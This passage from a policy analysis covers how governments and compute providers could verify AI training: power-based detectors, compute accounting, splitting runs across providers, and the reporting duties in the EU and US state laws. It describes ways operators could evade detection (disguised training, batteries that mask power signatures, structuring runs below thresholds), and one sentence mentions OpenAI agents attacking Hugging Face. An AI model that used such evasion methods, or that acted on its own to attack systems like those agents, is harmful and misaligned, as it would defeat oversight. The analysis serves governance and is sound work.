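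A classifier may still miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that is trained only on recordings of permitted work and flags everything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the reference recordings, the detector can later miss hidden training.

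Putting a probe on every chip in a large cluster would be a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single power meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations, their method detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, so they also tested a rule that combines the recordings and gives a false alarm on only about one day in a thousand. Against the best disguise they found, this rule caught 87 percent of training runs within a day. In a small test, that disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 percent.

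The power meter detects training only indirectly, through a rhythm in power use, and some large batches of inference have a similar rhythm. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also hide the rhythm, and a data center might install them anyway to protect the power grid.

A host could therefore probably recognize a large, ordinary training run by a customer that wasn't trying to hide it. Disguises that waste a third or more of the compute would also be a serious burden for a developer that is already short of chips. There is much less evidence about real frontier clusters. The hardware experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, all made by Nvidia, while much of Anthropic's capacity is on Google's and Amazon's chips. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Such a job mixes inference with training,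 so labeling it as one or the other may not describe it well.

### Estimating how much compute a customer used

Compute accounting means estimating how many FLOP a customer or a training run has used. The basic formula is

C = N × F × u × t

Here N is the number of accelerators, F is each one's top speed in FLOP per second, u is utilization (the share of that speed it actually reaches) and t is the time in seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses 100,000 accelerators with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days, at 40 percent utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

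C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The host knows N and t from its billing records, and can look up F. It often has to estimate u. If it knows nothing about utilization, it can calculate an upper limit by setting u to 100 percent.

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 40% utilization | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30% utilization | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% utilization | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
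| 100% utilization (upper limit) | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% utilization, with a number format that doubles the top speed | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last row matters because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, so a host can't assume that training uses a slower, more precise format. An error in F could therefore matter more than a moderate error in u.

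Developers may also count the calculations in a training run differently than their compute providers do. Training has a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much calculation. To save memory, developers sometimes repeat the forward pass. If they repeat all of it, the chips do four units of work instead of three. A developer that left out the repeated work would report 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 3.1 × 10^26, so a reporting rule has to specify whether to include it.

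Measurements can narrow the range, but only modestly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says there is no simple way to determine a chip's rate of calculation from outside, even with physical sensors. Power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, and Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy sets only a weak limit on how much an operator could have computed in secret. Counters inside the chip would give better measurements if the host could trust them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building in meters that record clock cycles or similar activity.

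A regulator could also ask the developer to list all its jobs, then check that they add up to the host's total. This would expose a large undeclared run but could miss a smaller one. In the example, an error of 5 percentage points in utilization changes the total by 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The total also covers everything the customer did on those chips. It sets an upper limit on the size of any one model trained there, but doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model or twenty small ones. If the customer divided the work among several providers, each would count only its own share.

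### Whether the host is an independent witness

Even good measurements are of little use to a regulator if the host won't report them honestly. Google hosts its own training runs, so a regulator would have no independent source of information about them.

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers and AI developers that are close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting," because both gain from rapid progress. Their examples in 2024 were Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of the developers they host. Financial regulators face a similar problem with companies that run their own banks.

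OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed with many more suppliers. Whether these suppliers are more likely than one invested partner to reveal a violation depends on whether a single supplier's records are enough to show it. Suppose, for illustration, that an invested partner that saw the whole run would report a violation 30 percent of the time, while each of five arm's-length hosts would do so 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If each of the five could recognize the violation from its own records, the chance that at least one would report it is 99.8 percent. But if the violation shows up only when the regulator combines all five hosts' records, all five have to report honestly, and the chance of that is 17 percent. In that case the partner is more likely to reveal the violation, even though it is less honest than any of the five hosts.

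An arm's-length host may also depend on its customer for revenue. SpaceX got over a third of its revenue from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, and a small neocloud could depend even more on one very large customer. Such a host might be less willing to report that customer than a hyperscaler would be if it had invested in the developer but earned most of its money elsewhere. New companies may also lack the staff to classify workloads well.

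Hosts that compete with Anthropic, such as SpaceX and Google, have a reason to report its violations and perhaps to exaggerate them. A regulator would want to check a rival's claim against other evidence, such as the electricity company's records of power use.

A legal duty to report could change the comparison. If it raised each arm's-length host's chance of reporting honestly to 95 percent, the chance of getting all five records would rise from 17 to 77 percent. It would probably make an invested partner more honest too, but the partner would still have more to gain than an arm's-length host from hiding a violation.

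## How training is divided among providers and what each one then sees

Besides dividing a single training run among several providers, a developer can use different providers for different stages of making one model.

### Different stages in different places

Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it with reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Developers also use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and they evaluate each version before release.

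Little communication is needed between the stages. For example, if a model has 10^12 parameters (weights), each stored in 2 bytes during training, the file is 2 terabytes. Moving it to another provider at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, which hardly matters for a stage that lasts weeks.

Developers can divide reinforcement learning further. Some machines generate attempts and send them back as text, while others update the weights and send out new copies. Sending a 2-terabyte copy every ten minutes would require a connection of about 27 gigabits per second. In May 2025, the startup Prime Intellect divided the work this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on machines spread across the internet.

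| Stage | What its host would probably see | What its host would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Many chips in steady use for weeks | Later training that improves the model |
| Reinforcement learning | A mix of inference and training | The compute already spent on the model |
| Generating training data | Inference | That the answers will train another model |
| Evaluation | Short periods of inference | Whether the developer will release the model |

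A provider that hosted only a model's pretraining could miss much of what makes the model capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The three may have shared one pretrained model, although the scores don't prove it. If they did, a provider could not assign the pretraining compute to just one of them.

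A model's training compute can also exceed 10^26 FLOP without any single host recording that much. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on one host for pretraining and 6 × 10^25 FLOP on another for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### One run across several sites

Developers usually divide a training run through data parallelism, in which each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. After every step, the sites average the weight changes they have computed, so that they all continue from the same model. Each exchange is about as large as the model.

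For the 2-terabyte model, that is 16 terabits in each direction. Dividing this by the time between exchanges gives the average speed the link needs.

| Time between exchanges | Speed needed in each direction |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 terabits per second |
| 10 seconds | 1.6 terabits per second |
| 1,000 seconds | 16 gigabits per second |
| 38 minutes | 7 gigabits per second |

Building a link of 1.6 terabits per second between two companies' data centers would be a major construction project, while ordinary commercial connections can provide 16 gigabits per second. But the slower link would take the full 1,000 seconds to move the data. If the chips stopped to wait for each exchange, they would be idle half the time, so they have to keep training while the data moves.

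The 38-minute interval comes from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024 (Kryś et al., 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*).

### Low-communication training

Sites can't simply exchange updates less often, because their copies of the model drift apart. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, deals with this in four steps:

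1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for many steps on its own data.
3. The sites calculate how far each copy has moved from the starting weights, and average these changes.
4. They use the average to update the shared weights, and begin again.

If θ is the shared weights at the start of a round, θ_m is site m's weights at the end and M is the number of sites, the average change is

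Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θ_m)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which produces much better models. Sites that exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step send a hundredth as much data.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), also lets sites work at different speeds. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for failed sites. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. A run divided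 among companies could in principle survive the loss of one of them in the same way.

However, every site in this design has a complete copy of the weights, and so does the central program. That program runs on CPUs, so a provider that supplies no accelerators could still hold all the weights.

The main results so far involve models much smaller than those at the frontier:

| Model | How the work was divided | Quality compared with ordinary training | Source |
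|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, joined at 2 to 5 gigabits per second | No separate score published | Google DeepMind |
| Google, 9 billion | Eight groups of chips | About equal | Douillard and colleagues |
| Google, 5 billion | Eight groups of chips | Text 69.8 against 70.1; images 58.8 against 58.7 | Douillard and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | Separate participants over the internet | No matched comparison | Covenant AI |

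*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the four-region run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In Google's tests, average accuracy was 64.1 percent with the method and 64.4 percent with ordinary training. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

In March 2026, Covenant AI, a group that trains models on machines belonging to many participants, announced a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, around a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Google's 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

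Nobody has published a comparison close to frontier scale. Google's researchers say the method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, but they tested it only up to 9 billion parameters. The number of sites matters too. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a way of combining updates that holds up better than DiLoCo as the number of workers grows, though the test used only a 178-million-parameter model. A frontier model also needs faster links. At 5 gigabits per second and 2 bytes per parameter, sending a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 38 seconds, while sending a trillion-parameter model takes 53 minutes.

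### What frontier developers are known to do

No frontier developer is publicly known to have divided one pretraining run among different companies' hardware. The known examples of frontier training across several sites each stay within one company's network. One is the training of Google's first Gemini model, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is unclear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were. Microsoft is connecting its data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber-optic cables, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. GeekWire reports that the linked sites will train models for OpenAI, among others.

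OpenAI comes closest to an exception. It uses the same network design in its largest Nvidia supercomputers, including Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and says it has trained several models with that design. The shared design would make it easier to move work between Oracle and Microsoft, but it doesn't show that one training run has used both. MPT Solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trains Claude on several makes of chip. That could mean that it trains different models on different chips, or that it uses different chips for different stages of training one model.

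Running stages at different providers is probably much more common than dividing a run, because it needs no special algorithm and no constant link between companies. Developers also have little technical need to divide a run. GeekWire describes each of Microsoft's linked data centers as holding hundreds of thousands of GPUs, while the run in the earlier accounting example used 100,000 accelerators. Even for much larger runs, Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over long distances, but its *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* also sketches how a 10-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

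Scarcity could still change this, because a developer that can't get 100,000 chips in one place may be able to get 25,000 in each of four places.

### Four providers below the threshold

The run in the accounting example took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. If four providers split it equally, each performs about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A law with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the whole run, but no provider's share reaches that amount.

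Each provider would see 25,000 accelerators in steady use, much like a complete training run of a smaller model. It would also see regular traffic to and from other data centers. With an exchange every 1,000 seconds, each site would send and receive about 15.6 petabytes over the 90 days. Heim and colleagues point out that the timing of such traffic can help show whether outside machines are part of a job. The provider couldn't tell from the traffic how much compute the other sites had used.

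The developer might also use the four providers one after another, moving the weights each time. If each provides all 100,000 accelerators for 22.5 days, it supplies the same total compute as it would if all four worked at once, but at four times the rate. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track a customer's rate of use as well as its total. At the faster rate, the customer would pass 10^26 FLOP with a single provider in 29 days, so that provider would have reason to ask questions well before then. With all four working at once, each would take 116 days to reach that total, and the rate would be a weaker warning.

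A developer may divide a training run among several providers simply because that is where it found chips. Dividing a run to keep each part below a reporting threshold is called structuring, a term from banking, where money launderers break up large payments to avoid automatic reports. A provider's records can be identical in both cases. Kryś and colleagues think that low-communication training makes structuring significantly more feasible, and that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

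### Would evasion need more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that structuring would be impractical for the most advanced models. They wrote that each new generation usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, so a threshold slightly above current models would be about a tenth of what the next generation needs. A developer would then have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and use them all without anyone noticing.

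The arithmetic is right, but whether splitting a run keeps each provider's share below the threshold depends on how far the run exceeds it. If a run takes C FLOP and the threshold is T FLOP, equal shares stay below the threshold only if there are more than C/T providers.

| Size of the run | Providers needed, threshold of 10^26 | Providers needed, threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 10 |
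| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 16 |
| 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 32 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 11 | 101 |

To keep every provider below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need eleven providers for a run ten times the threshold, but only four for a run about three times the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic each already rent from at least four companies. The work also has to be divided fairly evenly. In the four-provider example, any provider that did more than 32 percent of the work would exceed the threshold by itself.

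The tenfold assumption looked more reasonable in 2024 than it does now. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this includes training after pretraining. A developer could train such a model at one provider without crossing the threshold, so it would gain nothing from structuring. Kaplan credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so a new model can also be considerably better without ten times the compute.

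The argument may still work for the largest models. In a reply to backslashN, an outside commenter called Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a bigger model planned for 2027 might need about 1.5 × 10^27. Those guesses would imply at least four providers for Fable 5.0 and sixteen for the bigger model.

A lower threshold would make structuring much harder. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. The 3.1 × 10^26 run would then need 32 providers to stay below the threshold at each one, three times the number that Heim and colleagues thought impractical. But the lower threshold would also cover many more models. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers,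 because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

### What a provider would still notice

A provider would notice any frontier developer if it added up all of the customer's use instead of looking for one large run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, and Anthropic probably over 1 million. The next table shows how quickly a provider would record 10^26 FLOP for a customer with 1 million accelerators, assuming the same illustrative speed and utilization as before.

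| Accelerators at this host | Share of the customer's total | Time to record 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 289 days |
| 25,000 | 2.5% | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 days |
| 250,000 | 25% | 12 days |

Even a host with 1 percent of the customer's chips would reach 10^26 FLOP within a year. The biggest hosts would notice that much computation much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and says the company rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If those three supplied equal shares, each would provide about as much as OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2024.

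Dividing a run mainly hides which model the compute went into. Suppose the customer has 250,000 accelerators at each of four hosts. In 90 days, each host records 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, of which the divided run accounts for a tenth. The rest might be inference, experiments or other models. Each host knows that its customer is a very large AI developer but can't tell from its total whether that developer has trained a model above the threshold.

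Using many providers therefore does little to hide which companies are at the frontier from a government. It causes more difficulty if a model's training compute determines which safety duties apply. The developer knows how much compute each model used, and some information of this kind is becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company allocates its compute and its plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The providers' combined totals could then be used to check the developer's figures, since they set an upper limit on the compute it could have used.

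This works less well for a company that is not already a large AI developer. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 accelerators for 90 days, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour. If the run were divided equally among four hosts, each would supply 8,000 accelerators and receive about $35 million. Such a customer would be valuable but might not stand out at a large cloud company. Each host would record 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run would not trigger a check set at 10^26 but would trigger one set at 10^25 after about 36 days. backslashN worries that lower compute needs are bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

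Some critics doubt that governments can track AI through its hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses the researcher Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing," so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. The paper adds that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. Epoch AI finds that training over the internet has been growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but thinks the groups doing it are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Frontier developers already have that much compute, but most of it is in large data centers whose owners know who is renting them.

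## Who must report compute when training is split

When several companies host one training run, each knows only its own share of the compute, but the developer knows the total. The European Union and three US states have frontier AI laws that put reporting duties on the developer, so its legal duties are the same however many data centers it uses. But the authorities have to rely on the developer's own count, and some never receive one.

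### The lapsed US federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports from both developers and hardware owners. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections for the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data center with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second.

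Splitting a run could have affected only the duty to report clusters. In the earlier accounting example, 100,000 accelerators with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each would just reach 10^20 FLOP per second in one building. With 25,000 at each of four hosts, each group would reach a quarter of that speed, so no host would have to report unless the rented machines belonged to a bigger cluster. The developer would still have to report the run.

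In September 2024, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, proposed turning these duties into a quarterly report on training runs and clusters that companies had under way or planned within six months. Its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it had no explicit rule for compute used to generate synthetic data (training data that another model produces). President Trump later rescinded the order, and BIS never finalized the proposal.

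### The EU's threshold of 10^25

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. (The Act calls the developer the "provider," which does not mean a compute provider.) This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models already on the EU market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

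The EU counts all the compute used to improve a model before its release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. One is the accounting formula used earlier, which a developer with four hosts would apply to each cluster before adding the results. The other uses the model's size and the amount of training data, so it requires no information about the hosts.

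The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. It also expects developers to make an estimate before the main pretraining run begins, so the notice can arrive months before the model is finished.

What counts as training can matter more than where it happens. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The total is 1.15 × 10^26 with the synthetic data and 9.5 × 10^25 without it. Both figures are far above the EU's threshold, but under a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developer's duties would depend on whether the synthetic data counts.

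Splitting training between two *developers* can also change who has to report. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company added 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the second company would normally have no developer duties, even though its addition alone exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

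### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The list doesn't include synthetic data, so the developer in the last example could plausibly argue that its model is below the threshold. The law applies from the start of training if the developer intends to use that much compute. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the machines, where they are or how many companies supply them.

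Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include the training compute. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights.

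Frontier developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," but they have to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to tell California if a thief copied a model from one of its hosts and nobody was hurt. The law also did not apply to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large clusters to check their customers.

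*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a test based partly on training cost, then amended it to match California's definitions more closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of the three laws is mainly a system for tracking compute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American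 Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The table applies each rule to the four-host developer from the previous section. The developer used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total and 7.8 × 10^25 at each host, and is assumed to have more than $500 million in revenue.

| Rule | Threshold and status | Compute that counts | What the developer tells the authority | What the hosts tell it |
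|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; rescinded January 2025 | Training; no detailed counting rule | Training plans, security, test results | Location and power of any cluster at 10^20 FLOP per second |
| 2024 BIS proposal | 10^26; never final | Includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A quarterly notice, then answers to questions | A quarterly notice of any cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second |
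| EU AI Act | 10^25; applies since August 2025 | Also includes synthetic data | That the model passed the threshold, with supporting information | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; in force since January 2026 | Includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Risk summaries and serious incidents, but no compute total | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; in force from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | Registration and incidents | Nothing |
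| Illinois SB 315 | Modeled on California's; in force from January 2027 | Probably close to California's definition | Incidents, plus an outside audit from 2028 | Nothing |

None of the laws still in force requires the four hosts to file anything. For those laws, the last column would be the same if the developer had used a single host.

### Who could check the total

The European Commission is in the best position to ask for the total compute used in training. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes training compute and time, and the Commission's AI Office can demand to see it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion if revenue continued at the third-quarter pace of $17.0 billion per quarter. But these powers apply to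 the developer, so the Commission can't use them to demand records from an ordinary compute provider.

The AI Office could still compare the two estimates that its guidelines allow. At the earlier rate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer's hardware records showed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the same run, the AI Office could ask what the other half was used for. This comparison would catch careless mistakes and some lies, but it would miss a developer that falsified both sets of figures consistently.

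California has no comparable routine check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The attorney general can demand records during an investigation, possibly including the cloud providers' records, but needs a reason to start one. A developer that wrongly decided its model was below 10^26 operations might file nothing about it, which would look the same as having nothing to report.

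Whistleblowers are a promising check because a developer can't easily hide the size of a major run from the people who work on it. But the law protects only those employees of the developer who handle serious safety risks, which may exclude the engineers who know how much compute a run used. It doesn't protect hosts' employees, who would usually know only their own host's share of the total compute.

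An auditor with access to the developer's accounts could add up its payments to every host and compare the total with its list of training runs, which no host could do alone. Illinois will have audits from 2028, but it isn't clear that the auditors will look at compute. California has passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. In November 2026, the state's experts and officials recommended making outside verification mandatory at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to let in could do similar checks, but a developer can stop a voluntary arrangement when the results become inconvenient.

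State penalties are also much smaller than Europe's. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. For such a company, damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The biggest problem with a threshold of 10^26 may be that developers no longer need that much compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in an article quoted by backslashN that many of them "used considerably less."

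Anthropic didn't say which models were above the threshold. Vladimir_Nesov, the commenter who replied to backslashN, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that Mythos and Fable were probably above it. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one frontier model is enough. But most of the law's duties apply only to frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for an Opus model below the threshold, for example. SB 53 encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report critical incidents involving such models.

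A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold but at nine times the EU's, regardless of how many companies hosted the training. The difference between the two thresholds therefore affects far more models than splitting training across providers does.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, according to outside analysts, only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to cross that line soon. It also warned that better algorithms could put more capable and risky models below the line. Kaplan's figures suggest that this has already happened, and it could continue quickly. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year (an illustrative rate), a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^25 in a little over two years.

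Legislators could lower the threshold, as Anthropic has recommended, but in California this would take another law. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the changes. The California Department of Technology must produce the first report by January 1, 2027. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

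### Capability, revenue and cost as triggers

Some critics want to replace compute with a more direct measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below 10^26 operations, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A law triggered by test results could cover such a model regardless of how efficiently it was trained or how many cloud providers hosted the training, because evaluators test the finished model.

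The EU already allows something like this. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk after considering its abilities, number of users and other factors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that, as an exception, it doesn't pose systemic risk.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of the research group METR who calls this measure "directionally much better than just compute," because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. But Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could improve a model a great deal without changing its score.

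Capability triggers take effect late because nobody can test a model before it exists. By then, the developer has already used the compute and may have copied the weights to several hosts. Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover. The late timing is a disadvantage under California's rules for the annual report. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria the department must consider, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the result.

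Compute does well on the first two of those criteria. A developer has to plan a large run in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Compute does less well on the third when a developer uses several hosts, because an outsider would need records from all of them. Revenue does well on all three. Companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors, and it doesn't depend on where they train their models.

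But revenue is a poor indicator of what a company is building. A large software company could exceed $500 million without training any models, while a well-funded startup could train a frontier model before selling a product. Under SB 53, that startup would have to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report when it released its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing developer could be worth many billions of dollars before the full requirements applied to it.

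Some legislators have tried setting thresholds by spending instead of compute. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A developer can add up payments to four hosts as easily as payments to one, but it still has to decide which model each payment was for. Spending also varies with prices. The run in the earlier example would cost $432 million at $2 per accelerator-hour and half as much at $1, although the model would be the same.

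Combining several triggers would close some of these gaps. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and number of employees, and adds a separate test of capability. A developer would find it hard to avoid every trigger on that list, but might also have trouble working out whether the law applied. Reason Foundation argues for one shared definition, warning that the rules will become even more complicated if five or ten more states adopt their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

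The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it can serve as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid the groundwork for SB 53, favored compute over other measures of a model's cost but advised combining it with other criteria for most purposes. A low threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, could require only a brief notice to the government. Test results and the developer's size could then determine whether heavier duties apply. Including a harmless model by mistake would then be less of a burden, and the low threshold would leave out fewer risky ones. It would still miss dangerous models that need very little compute, so a government would need another source of information about those.

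### Limits on how developers use their compute

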